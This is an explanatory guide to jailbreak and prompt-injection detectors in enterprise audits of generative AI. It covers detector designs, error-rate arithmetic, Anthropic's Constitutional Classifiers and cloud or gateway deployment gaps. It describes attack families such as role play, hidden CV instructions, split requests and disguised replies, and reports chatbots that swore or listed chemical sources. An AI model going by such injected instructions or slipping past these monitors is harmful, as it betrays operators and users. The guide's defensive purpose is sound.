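# Using jailbreak detectors in enterprise security audits of generative AI systems

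## What is a jailbreak detector, and what does it do in a security audit?

A jailbreak detector is a classifier, usually a machine-learning model, that reads the text going into or coming out of a generative AI system and scores it for signs that someone is trying to make the system break its rules. Companies add these detectors to assistants they build on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind products like ChatGPT. Security auditors test the detectors as safeguards and use the detectors' records to learn what people have tried to do to the system.

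For example, a parcel company might have a customer-service assistant on its website. The assistant's system prompt, a set of hidden instructions, limits it to questions about deliveries and requires a polite tone. One customer asks how to change her delivery address. The detector scores her message 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is below the company's cut-off of 0.5, so the message goes to the model and she gets her answer. Another customer asks the assistant to play a character who has no rules and to insult the company in that role. This message scores 0.94, so the software around the detector blocks it before it reaches the model, returns a stock reply and logs the time, account, score and action taken.

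That company and its scores are made up, but DPD is a real logistics firm. In January 2024 it turned off its AI customer-service bot after customers realised that the bot would use foul language on command, according to an article in The Economist quoted in *Why AI systems might never be secure* (Willison, 2025). Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* reports that researchers got Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to produce a detailed list of places to acquire dangerous chemicals, and that ordinary users used it as a free general-purpose chatbot.

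### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and guardrails

A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to do something its developer or operator has forbidden. The second customer's message was a simple attempt that used role play in a single request. Microsoft describes other jailbreaks that gradually shift a conversation over several turns, and some that insert strings with no obvious meaning to a human reader.

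Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions in place of its operator's or user's. It works because an LLM application puts the developer's instructions and other people's text into one prompt. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that the model has no separate channels for data and instructions and only predicts the next token (a small piece of text). The injection is direct when the user types the hostile text, and indirect when the text arrives in a document, a web page or the result of a software tool. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses an LLM to score CVs. A candidate doesn't need to use the system to attack it, because he can hide a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview.

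The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) points out that the victim of an indirect injection is often the primary user. At the parcel company, that might be an employee who asks the assistant to summarise an emailed complaint.

People in the field use "jailbreak" inconsistently, so an auditor has to settle its meaning before agreeing what to test. NIST's glossary defines a jailbreak as a direct attack, carried out by the system's own user, while Microsoft counts indirect prompt injection as one of the two basic families of jailbreak. A supplier's promise of "jailbreak detection" therefore may not cover incoming documents. Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Prompt Shields* explains that its detector, Prompt Shields, has one function for user prompts and another for documents, and a company could plausibly switch on the first and forget the second. That would leave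 the system open to indirect attacks, which Microsoft's *Safeguarding AI against jailbreaks and other prompt attacks* describes as more dangerous because they can give an outsider access to privileged information.

A jailbreak detector is one kind of guardrail, which is any filter or rule outside the model that checks its inputs or outputs. *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market*, a study by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes several other kinds, including content moderation filters, which scan for content such as hate speech and violence, and data loss prevention filters, which scan for data such as card numbers and confidential business information. Neither of these filters would find anything to match in a polite message that talks the assistant into an unauthorised refund.

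### The detector and the model's own refusals

Developers also train their models to decline certain requests, and it is easy to credit the detector with refusals that came from the model. Unit 42 distinguishes this training, called alignment, which shapes the model's own behaviour, from a guardrail, which is an external filter that its operator can update without changing the model. The parcel company rents its model from a developer, so it can't retrain the refusals, and they may change when the developer releases a new version. But the company chooses the detector, sets its cut-off and can replace it.

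The model's developer can also run its own classifiers between the company's detector and the model. *Protecting LLMs from Jailbreaks*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote out what its model should and should not answer and trained small classifiers to enforce those rules. An unsuccessful jailbreak attempt may therefore have failed at the company's detector, the developer's classifier or the model itself, and the customer's screen doesn't necessarily show which.

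Unit 42 tested the filters of three cloud platforms with 123 jailbreak prompts. The output filters, which check the model's replies, blocked two replies on one platform, one on another and none on the third. These low counts don't by themselves show that the filters failed, because in many cases the model had already refused and there was no harmful reply to block. An auditor who looked only at the final replies would overrate the filters by crediting them with the model's own refusals.

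Having both layers is better than having one, but it is hard to say how much better. Suppose the detector misses one attack in five and the model complies with one in five. If the failures were independent, one attack in twenty-five would succeed. But NIST warns that LLM-based detection systems may fail in ways that correlate with the failures of the models they monitor. In the worst case, the same fifth of attacks gets past both.

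### From keyword lists to cloud products

The crudest guardrail is a list of forbidden words or phrases. Such lists are cheap, and companies still use them. According to Fast Company, Reddit users worked out in late 2025 that Amazon had put a simple keyword filter around Rufus. David C advises caution with these lists because an attacker has endless ways to rephrase. Moderation classifiers generalise better, but they look for harmful subject matter, which an injection need not contain. Dedicated detectors followed after "prompt injection" got its name in 2022. According to Microsoft's *Announcing new tools in Azure AI*, the company released one in November 2023 as "jailbreak risk detection", then renamed it Prompt Shields in 2024 and added a detector for indirect attacks. Microsoft also promised that the new version would detect direct attacks better, according to Laptop Mag's *No more napalm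 with Granny*. By early 2025, all three cloud platforms in Unit 42's comparison offered a filter against prompt injection. Microsoft now lists Prompt Shields as one of the content filters on its AI platform, alongside a tool for automated attack testing. For many companies, then, the detector is a setting in a cloud console that may be on or off.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

The cut-off in the parcel company's system is the threshold: the detector flags any message that scores above it. Suppose the company takes 100 messages, and people who know what they are looking at label 10 of them as attacks and 90 as harmless. With the threshold at 0.5, the detector sorts them like this:

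| | Attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Passed | 2 | 81 | 83 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The detection rate is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are attacks, here 8 of 17, or about 47%, so more than half of the flagged messages are harmless. Precision falls further as attacks become rarer in the traffic.

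The users a detector wrongly flags are probably mostly people whose harmless messages resemble attacks. Testers call these messages hard negatives. For example, a detector might flag a customer who tells the assistant to ignore the address she gave earlier. In Unit 42's tests, filters on every platform wrongly flagged requests for code review, perhaps because they misclassified harmless code as an exploit.

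Overall accuracy is a poor summary of such a table because the detector classifies 89 of the 100 messages correctly, while a detector that never flagged anything would classify 90 correctly.

A higher threshold produces fewer false positives but more missed attacks. At 0.9, the same detector might flag 5 of the attacks and 1 of the harmless messages, for a detection rate of 50%, a false-positive rate of about 1% and a precision of 83%. The detection rate and false-positive rate at a given threshold are together called an operating point. A vendor's detection rate is nearly worthless without the false-positive rate at the same threshold, because a detector that flags every message has a detection rate of 100%.

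Unit 42 notes that platforms commonly label their strictest filter level "Low", meaning a low tolerance for risk, and a relaxed one "High". An auditor looking at a screenshot of the configuration could easily mistake a strict setting for a relaxed one, or the reverse.

### Two roles in an audit

In auditing, a control is a testable measure meant to reduce a stated risk. The parcel company might list the risk that customers make the assistant produce abusive replies, and name the detector as the control. The auditor then checks whether every message passes through the detector and how many attacks it catches. The auditor also checks operating effectiveness, which means whether the control worked as intended throughout the audit period, say from January to December. David C tells buyers to beware of products that claim to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who understand how they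 reduce it. For an auditor, that means the company should make a testable claim, with a stated detection rate on stated kinds of attack.

The detector is also a source of audit evidence, because its scores and blocks leave records. Microsoft's cloud monitoring, for example, charts the volume, severity and category of blocked inputs and outputs over time and reports on users who repeatedly send harmful requests. According to Microsoft, its security product Defender for Cloud reviews prompts and responses for suspicious behaviour and uses Prompt Shields to detect jailbreaks. An auditor can use records like these to establish that the detector was running on a given day, at which threshold, and what the security team did about that week's alerts.

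They can also help establish whether an incident happened. Viral posts claimed that users had got McDonald's customer-service assistant to debug Python code. A source familiar with the matter told Fast Company that an internal investigation had found no evidence of this and that the screenshots were believed to be fake. An outsider can't judge how reliable that denial is without knowing what the company records.

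People confuse the two roles when they offer the detector's alerts as proof that it works. In the example above, nine of the 17 entries in the alert log concern harmless messages, and the two attacks that got through are missing. If an engineer had set the threshold to 1.0 by mistake, the log would be empty, which an auditor could mistake for a year with few or no attacks.

To find the detection rate, the auditor needs attacks that she has identified without relying on the detector. She can send test prompts herself, or have people read and label a sample of the messages the detector let through. Logs kept whether or not the detector fired also help. Microsoft recommends logging conversation transcripts, the system prompt and the model's completions. David C would add tool use and API calls (requests from the assistant to other software), partly because an attacker will probably need several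 tries and failed calls can reveal the early ones.

Once the auditor has measured the detector's error rates, she can use the alert log to estimate the number of attacks. Suppose the detector flags F of N messages, with detection rate d and false-positive rate f. If A is the unknown number of attacks, then F = dA + f(N − A), which gives A = (F − fN) / (d − f). With the numbers from the table, A = (17 − 10) / (0.8 − 0.1) = 10, the true number of attacks. This exact match overstates the formula's accuracy, because the rates were calculated from the same messages. In practice the auditor measures d on her test attacks, and if the detector does worse on real attackers' techniques, the formula will undercount their attacks.

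### Audit, red teaming, benchmark and certification

A security audit checks a company's controls against criteria written in advance. The board or its audit committee typically asks the company's internal auditors to do it. An outside firm may do it instead, often because a large customer or a regulator wants the result, and the audited company usually pays.

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it with permission. The security or product team typically orders it, often before a launch, and the testers can try whatever they think might work. A successful attack shows that the system has a vulnerability, but finding none is weaker evidence that the system is secure, since NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could find. An auditor can use a red-team exercise as one of her tests, but it won't show whether anyone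 was reading the alerts in an earlier month, such as June.

A vendor benchmark is a vendor-commissioned comparison of products on a fixed set of prompts. Unit 42's comparison, a fairly careful example, tested three anonymised platforms with 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreak prompts, using the same underlying model throughout. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products for protecting AI systems and lists them in the study, which is a reason to read the method closely but not to dismiss the numbers. The bigger problem for an auditor is that Unit 42 set every filter to its strictest level. One platform then blocked 131 of the 1,000 harmless prompts, more than many companies would accept in customer service. The jailbreak prompts were also all single messages, so the results don't cover attacks that build up over a conversation.

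In certification, an outside body issues a certificate stating that an organisation or a product meets a published standard. The organisation applies and pays for the certificate, usually so that it can show it to customers. The certificate's value as evidence about a detector depends on the standard. If the standard requires only that a company have a process for managing AI risks, the company can pass with a detector that misses half the attacks.

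## How do detectors decide that a prompt is an attack?

Every jailbreak detector reduces a text to a score or a yes-or-no answer, but detectors use different methods to produce that result, and the method limits which attacks a detector can catch. For example, a detector that checks only prompts will miss an attack whose harm appears only in the reply. Auditors therefore need to know a detector's design before choosing their test attacks.

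### Rules and blocklists

Rule-based guardrails use keyword lists, like the one around Amazon's Rufus, and more general patterns. Engineers usually write these patterns as regular expressions, a notation that can describe, for example, any run of sixteen digits. A prompt either matches a rule or doesn't, and it gets no score. In *SoK*, a survey and test of jailbreak guardrails, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) credit rules with transparency. An auditor can read the rule that fired and reconstruct every decision. But rephrasing a prompt can defeat both keywords and patterns.

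Rules also flag harmless text. *JavelinGuard* (Datta and Rajasekar, 2025), a paper from a security vendor, describes a prompt in a public test set that asks for help translating a historical novel for a class assignment. The prompt also tells the model to override all previous requests, and the test set labels it a jailbreak. Datta and Rajasekar call the label a mistake of the kind that keyword triggers produce, because the prompt's purpose is academic. An operator might disagree and want to flag any attempt to override its instructions, whatever the purpose.

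### Perplexity filters

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Perplexity measures how improbable a whole text is according to such a model. For a text of N tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_N, the formula is:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model assigns to token i given the tokens before it. If a text has four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/256, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. If the last two tokens were part of a random string and had a probability of 1/10,000 each, the perplexity would be about 168. The filter flags any text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold.

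A perplexity filter works against attacks in which a computer search has attached an unreadable string to a request, but against little else. Wang and colleagues computed perplexity with Llama-2-7B, an older open model from Meta, and set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plainly worded harmful request in a public benchmark. The filter caught 38% of the attacks with unreadable strings and none of the attacks in eight other sets, most of which consist of ordinary readable language. On harmless prompts that sound harmful, it had the lowest false-positive rate of the 13 guardrail set-ups they compared. It added negligible delay, but it has to keep a language model in memory. At the parcel company, it would probably be most likely to wrongly flag messages that are full of tracking codes or in a language that its model handles badly.

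### Embeddings with a conventional classifier

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The detector then classifies the vector, which is a much older problem than classifying text and takes much less computation.

In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) of NVIDIA tested several ways to classify a prompt from its embedding, a vector that represents its text. The simplest method stores the vectors of known jailbreaks and harmless prompts in a database. When a new prompt arrives, the software finds the stored vectors closest to it and averages their labels. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is u·v / (|u||v|) for vectors u and v and equals 1 when they point in the same direction. Another method feeds the vector to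 a random forest, a set of 100 decision trees that vote on the label.

One evaluation used 17,085 prompts, including 1,580 jailbreaks, and held back a fifth for testing. In the test set, the best random forest caught 78% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the harmless prompts. The database method with one nearest neighbour caught 88% and wrongly flagged 3.1%. Neither result is plainly better, because the two methods make different trade-offs between missed jailbreaks and false alarms. The results also depend heavily on the test data. The same random forest missed 4% of the jailbreaks in one public collection and 81% in another.

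A security team can add a newly discovered attack to the database without retraining anything. The stored examples are therefore part of the detector's version, and the auditor needs to know what the database held during the audit period. An attack that resembles none of the stored or training examples is likely to get through. The maximum input length depends on the embedding model, and ranged from 512 to 8,192 tokens among the four that Galinkin and Sablotny used.

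### One prompt through a fine-tuned encoder

Some detectors are built from encoders, which are language models that read a whole text at once and output numbers instead of more text. A developer fine-tunes an existing encoder, which means training it further on prompts labelled as attacks or harmless. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* documents a free detector of this type. The detector comes in two sizes, with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and labels each text "benign" or "malicious".

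Suppose one of the parcel company's customers pastes in a long complaint about a lost package and, in the last few lines, asks the assistant to abandon its rules. The company runs Prompt Guard 2 with a threshold of 0.5. The scores in this example are made up.

1. A program called a tokenizer splits the message into 700 tokens and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary.
2. Prompt Guard 2 accepts at most 512 tokens. If the company's software keeps the first 512 and drops the rest, the customer's request never reaches the detector. Meta recommends splitting long prompts into segments and scanning each one. The company follows this advice and gets one segment of 512 tokens and another of 188.
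3. The encoder computes a vector for each token, taking account of the tokens on both sides. The word "rules" therefore gets one vector in a question about customs forms and another in a demand to abandon them.
4. The detector condenses the token vectors of each segment into one, either by averaging them or by using the vector of a special token at the start. A final layer turns this into a single number z, called a logit, and the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z) converts it to a score between 0 and 1. The first segment gets z = −5 and a score of 0.007, and the second gets z = 2.2 and a score of 0.90.
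5. The company's software takes the higher score, 0.90, and compares it with the threshold. The message is over the line.
6. The software blocks the message and logs the event. Prompt Guard 2 only supplied the scores, so a different company could log the same message and let it through.

Minor settings can reverse this outcome. *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M GEOInjection*, the model card for an adaptation of Meta's detector, specifies a threshold of 0.9808, which its developer chose to keep false positives at or below 2% on development data. At that threshold, the message above would pass. The card also says to shorten long texts by cutting from the beginning when the attack is at the end. An auditor who knows only that a company "uses Prompt Guard 2" doesn't know either setting.

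Splitting a document also makes a false positive more likely, because the detector could wrongly flag any of the segments. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%, of harmless ten-segment documents. Errors on segments of the same document aren't independent, so the true figure is probably lower, but it will still exceed 1%.

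These encoders are fast and cheap. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the larger model takes 92.4 milliseconds to classify 512 tokens on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, and the smaller takes 19.3. Groq's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* lists a hosted price of $0.04 per million input tokens, so scanning a million messages of 500 tokens each would cost $20. In Meta's own tests, the larger model detected 97.5% of English attacks and the smaller detected 88.7%, both at a false-positive rate of 1%. The first version of Prompt Guard, also with 86 million parameters, detected only 21.2% in the same test, so a company that never upgraded may have a much weaker detector with almost the same name.

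Meta trained the larger model on attacks in English and other languages, and suggests the smaller one to developers who need only English. Neither model identifies the type of attack, because Meta dropped the first version's separate "injection" label. Datta and Rajasekar built larger encoders, mostly of around 400 million parameters, that score jailbreaks and prompt injections separately and accept 4,096 or 8,192 tokens. None of these models takes the operator's own rules into account unless somebody trains it on them. Meta sensibly recommends fine-tuning on data from the application, but a company that does so can no longer cite Meta's test results for its detector.

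### Guard language models

A guard language model is an LLM fine-tuned to write a safety verdict. Llama Guard, also from Meta, first labels a text safe or unsafe and then names a category of harm. The version that Wang and colleagues tested has 7 billion parameters, about 80 times as many as the larger Prompt Guard 2 model. The extra size lets the model detect meaning and context that a small encoder might miss, but it also requires more memory and computation.

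Llama Guard checks only for its categories of harmful content, so it can miss the unauthorised refund for the same reason a moderation filter can. Datta and Rajasekar also criticise guard models of this kind for treating harmful content as a jailbreak even when the user did not try to get round any safeguards. The number of Llama Guard alerts is therefore a poor measure of how many jailbreaks were attempted.

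Some newer guards write out their reasoning before the verdict. Wang and colleagues tested one of these, GuardReasoner, on nine attack sets. When it read the prompt, attacks on the protected model succeeded 13.5% of the time on average, the lowest rate in the tests, compared with 23.7% when the same model had no guardrail. GuardReasoner was also among the slowest guards and used the most memory. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) notes that reasoning guards don't consistently beat guards that answer directly.

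The written reasoning may be weaker audit evidence than it seems. Islam and colleagues warn that it can be plausible without reflecting the actual basis of the verdict. Their guard, ARBITER, generates an argument for a harmless reading of the prompt and then one for a harmful reading, compares the two, and quotes the phrases behind any "unsafe" verdict. A tester can check the quoted phrases, for example by removing them and seeing whether the verdict changes, but can't check free-form reasoning this way.

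### A general model as judge

A company can also skip the training and ask an ordinary LLM whether a prompt is an attack. This design is the easiest to adapt, because the instruction to the LLM can include the company's own rules about refunds or tone. Because the instruction is part of the detector, changing a sentence in it may change the error rates. Wang and colleagues tested SelfDefend, which uses a second LLM instance as a checker, with two instructions. The checker missed 42.5% of attacks on average when it looked directly for harmful passages, and 36.1% when it first summarised what the user wanted.

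Early results with general judges were poor. Galinkin and Sablotny found that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, wrongly flagged 3% of the harmless prompts in their own test set and 72% of those in a public collection. That model is several generations old, so its scores are weak evidence of how a current model would perform. But an LLM judge of any generation is itself open to prompt injection, because it reads text that an attacker may have written.

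Testing is also difficult because an LLM normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can get "safe" in one run and "unsafe" in the next. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid this by reading the probabilities directly. They ask the judge to grade a prompt's maliciousness from 0 to 9, then average the digits, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives a probability of 0.6 to the digit 7, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 2, the grade is 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 6.8.

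SelfGrader then asks for a grade of how benign the prompt is, to offset any bias in the wording of the first question. With equal weights, the final score is ½s⁺ + ½(9 − s⁻), where s⁺ is the maliciousness grade and s⁻ is the benignness grade. The prompt above has s⁻ = 1.6, so its final score is 7.1, and the software blocks it if that exceeds the threshold. The method works only if the judge's provider exposes these token-level numbers. Otherwise the auditor has to send each test prompt several times and record how often the verdict changes.

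### Detectors that read the model's activations

The designs so far work on text. Another group of detectors works on activations, the numbers that the protected model itself computes at each of its layers as it processes each token. The simplest is a linear probe. It takes the activations h at a token, multiplies them by a list of learned weights w, adds a constant b and converts the sum to a score:

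score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The protected model already computes h, so the probe adds almost no work. In the Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a probe on all 46 layers of an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate LLM with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, some 21,000 times as many.

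A raw probe's score fluctuates from token to token, so one odd token could stop a harmless reply. The Anthropic team therefore trained its probe on the average over 16 consecutive tokens, so that a high score requires sustained evidence. The team also gave more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most likely to be harmful. This keeps the probe from learning to give a harmless opening sentence a high score because some replies that began that way later became harmful. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, the probe nearly matched a separate classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

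Detectors that use activations can be slow. Gradient Cuff, which analyses how the model's tendency to refuse changes around a given prompt, was among the slowest guardrails in Wang and colleagues' comparison. All these detectors also need access to the model's internals. The parcel company rents its model, so it can't install a probe, and its auditor can't inspect one that the developer runs. Somebody also has to retrain and retest a probe whenever the developer releases a new version of the model, because the activations change.

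### Constitutional Classifiers, exchanges and cascades

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers combine several of these designs, and their developers have published how the combination changed. The classifiers guard the Claude models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they would not protect the parcel company's refunds.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers fine-tuned on examples generated from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted content. The list permits explaining high-school chemistry, for example, but not purifying restricted chemicals. An LLM without safety training wrote prompts and replies for each category, and the researchers expanded the set with translations, paraphrases and known jailbreak techniques. The first classifier scores the prompt. The second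 scores the reply after every token and stops it as soon as the score crosses a set threshold.

Anthropic tested two versions of this system. For an early prototype, it invited 405 people to find a universal jailbreak, a strategy that works on nearly all the questions in a domain, and offered up to $15,000. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions at even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused far too many harmless requests. An improved version, built for chemical weapons only, refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts in an automated test, compared with 14% without the classifiers. It raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. These tests therefore don't show that a single version can both withstand thousands of hours of human attack and keep refusals at a tolerable rate.

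One apparent universal jailbreak reported in the first exercise was actually a software fault that let participants receive up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply. Because the software around a working classifier can fail in this way, an auditor should test the two together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a later summary, reports that a bug-bounty programme did produce one universal jailbreak against the first generation of classifiers.

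Cunningham and colleagues found that the first-generation classifiers handled two families of attack badly. One spreads a request across harmless-looking pieces, and the other disguises the reply so that it makes sense only when read with the prompt. Both work because each classifier reads only half of the conversation. The team replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt while the model is still writing. Context can also reduce false positives. When Wang and colleagues gave the guard model WildGuard replies as well as prompts, its false-positive rate on harmless prompts that sound harmful fell from above 10% to below 5%.

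The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the pair, so the team put it in a cascade, where a first detector scores all traffic and passes only the doubtful cases to a second one that uses more compute. If the first detector uses c₁ compute per exchange, the second uses c₂, and a share p of exchanges goes on to the second stage, the average compute per exchange is c₁ + p·c₂. In Anthropic's first cascade, c₁ was about a third of c₂ and p was about 10%, so the average was about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. Faster software and newer models reduced compute further.

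The first stage is the weak point because an attack that it misses never reaches the second. If the first stage sends 95% of attacks to the second, and the second catches 90% of those, the cascade catches 0.95 × 0.90, or about 86%, of all attacks. Developers can set the first threshold low, since a false alarm there uses some computation but the customer never notices it.

In the final system, a linear probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then averages the two logits, with weights of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The average helps because the two make different mistakes: their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less than those of two text-based classifiers did. Anthropic reports these results for the four systems:

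| System | Computing cost of the safeguard (first generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found, and red-team queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| First generation, rebuilt | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier cascade | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

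A high-risk vulnerability here is an attack that got more than five of eight forbidden questions answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. Anthropic developed the classifiers and measured these figures itself. In its paper, Anthropic thanks the UK and US government AI institutes and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but the table comes from Anthropic's own programme.

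The reduction in computation is large and credible; Anthropic puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1%. The gain in robustness is less certain because it is based on only a handful of successful attacks. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 queries would yield 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average. If vulnerabilities occur independently, a system no better than the old one would still show one or none about 12% of the time. The team also changed the questions, the rewards and the protected model between rounds. Nobody in the programme found a universal jailbreak against either cascade, but expert red teamers outside it found some against the first, using automated tools and substantial effort.

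Anthropic announced that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The fall is about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, when measured against the rebuilt first-generation system in the table, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.050% comes from a month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, from December 2025 to January 2026, in which the classifiers scored real exchanges without controlling the replies. The announcement describes this figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the rate on all queries. The two rates should be close, since nearly all traffic is presumably harmless, but an auditor who wants a false-positive rate needs someone to read the flagged exchanges and determine which were harmless.

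### Facts to collect before testing

An auditor needs the following facts about each design before she can plan a test or repeat one later. A cascade needs a row for each stage, plus the share of traffic each stage passes on.

| Design | Version | Training data | Context length | Languages | Latency | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and blocklists | Full rule list, with dates of changes | None; ask which incidents led to new rules | Usually the whole text, but check for a limit | Languages of the rules | Negligible | Match or no match |
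| Perplexity filter | Language model and threshold | Texts behind the choice of threshold | Limit of the language model | Languages the model handles well | One pass through the model | Perplexity, if the software logs it |
| Embeddings with a classifier | Embedding model, classifier and stored examples | Sources of known attacks; overlap with the test prompts | 512 to 8,192 tokens in NVIDIA's comparison | Languages of both the embedding model and the examples | One embedding and a lookup or vote | Similarity or class score |
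| Fine-tuned encoder | Model, size, any further fine-tuning, threshold | Attack families and hard negatives; overlap with the test prompts | 512 tokens for Prompt Guard 2; ask whether the software cuts or splits | Check each size separately | 19 to 92 ms per 512 tokens in Meta's tests | Available if the company runs the model; otherwise ask the supplier |
| Guard language model | Model and list of harm categories | Labelled prompts and replies; any company policies | Limit for the prompt and reply together | Test each language in use | Longer if it writes out reasoning | Often only a label and category |
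| General model as judge | Model release and full text of the instruction | Often undisclosed; collect any examples in the instruction | Limit minus the length of the instruction | Test each language in use | At least one extra model call | Only if the provider exposes token probabilities |
| Activation probe | Protected model's release and the probe's own version | Labelled exchanges, and who or what labelled them | Ask how the probe handles long exchanges | Test each language in use | Almost none for a linear probe | Usually visible only to whoever runs the model |
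| Exchange classifier | Classifier, threshold, and when it starts scoring the reply | Whole exchanges or separate prompts and replies | Ask how many earlier turns it reads | Languages of both prompts and replies | Depends on how often it scores the reply | Ask for the score at the point where it stopped the reply |

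## How do companies build detectors into their prompt pipelines?

Companies can put detectors in the cloud service that runs the model, in a gateway between their applications and the models, in an application's own code, or in the network tools that monitor employees' use of outside chatbots. A large company may have detectors in several of these places, with different settings in each. A detector can flag only the text that reaches it, so an auditor needs to know which route each kind of message takes before testing.

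### In the cloud provider's model service

The parcel company's simplest option is to switch on the detector that comes with its rented model. On Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, a guardrail is a named set of controls. Each control specifies a risk, the points at which to check for it and the action to take. Microsoft offers checks on the user's input and the final output. For agents, which are models that can use tools such as a refund system, it also offers checks on tool calls and tool responses, both in preview.

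A company that accepts the default settings gets only part of this protection. As of December 2025, Microsoft's Prompt Shields was on by default for direct attacks but off for indirect ones. Even with both shields on, developers have to put tags around each document in a prompt so that the detector can scan it for indirect attacks, according to Microsoft's configuration guide. If the parcel company's software pastes an emailed complaint into the prompt without tags, the detector can't scan the complaint for indirect attacks. For direct attacks, the detector checks only the user's latest message.

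A screenshot of the guardrail settings doesn't prove that they applied to every message. According to the same guide, a developer can name a different guardrail in the header of a single request, which overrides the one on the model. An agent's guardrail also fully replaces the guardrail of its underlying model. In an example from Microsoft, the model has a strict-sounding setting for violent content, but the agent's guardrail has a different setting and doesn't scan tool calls or tool responses. To limit such gaps, administrators can require minimum guardrails for all model deployments in a subscription, according to Microsoft.

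Foundry's guardrails don't cover audio models such as Whisper, or agents built outside Microsoft's agent service. In Google's agent platform, Google's equivalent detector, Model Armor, checks only text going to and from Gemini models, and only when the reply arrives in one piece, according to Google Cloud.

Amazon's counterpart is Bedrock Guardrails. Writer, which sells an AI platform that connects to it, lists its features as content filters, forbidden topics, word filters, filters for sensitive information and checks of replies against source material. A company can use several of these without any jailbreak detection, so an auditor learns very little from seeing the product named in a control description.

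Netskope's *Why Native AI Guardrails Fail SecOps* (2026) argues that companies shouldn't rely on guardrails from model providers at all. It says these guardrails protect the provider's interests, leave no clear record of why they fired and don't cover the tools around the model. Netskope sells a competing product. Its complaint about records fits a model developer's built-in classifiers better than a configurable cloud filter. Microsoft says that Prompt Shields, for example, returns "detected" and "filtered" values with each request. The complaint about tools is fairer, since Microsoft's tool checks are in preview and cover only some agents.

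### In a gateway

Companies can place a detector in a gateway, a server that receives requests from many applications and forwards them to models. The detector can then apply one policy to every application, even when the applications use models from different suppliers. Google Cloud offers its detector, Model Armor, through several gateways and load balancers, and says most of these integrations work with models in any cloud.

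A gateway misses any request that doesn't pass through it. Suppose a marketing team at the parcel company buys its own access to a model and calls it directly. The gateway's log will show no failures, because the team's requests never reached the gateway. The auditor can look for such gaps by comparing the number of requests on the model supplier's invoice with the number in the gateway's log.

The detector may also skip some of the traffic that does pass through. According to Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, which documents a connection between Kong's gateway and Google's detector, the software inspects only chat prompts and responses, not requests for embeddings, which companies use to index documents for later retrieval. A hostile instruction in a supplier's document could enter the index unchecked, and the company would then depend on a check at retrieval to catch it.

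Two detectors on the same route can interfere with each other. Kong, a gateway supplier, recommends turning off Google's platform-wide minimum settings for Model Armor because they fail with some kinds of traffic, including streamed replies. An engineer may have turned those settings off on Kong's advice, though an auditor who found them off might reasonably report a weakness.

### In the application's code

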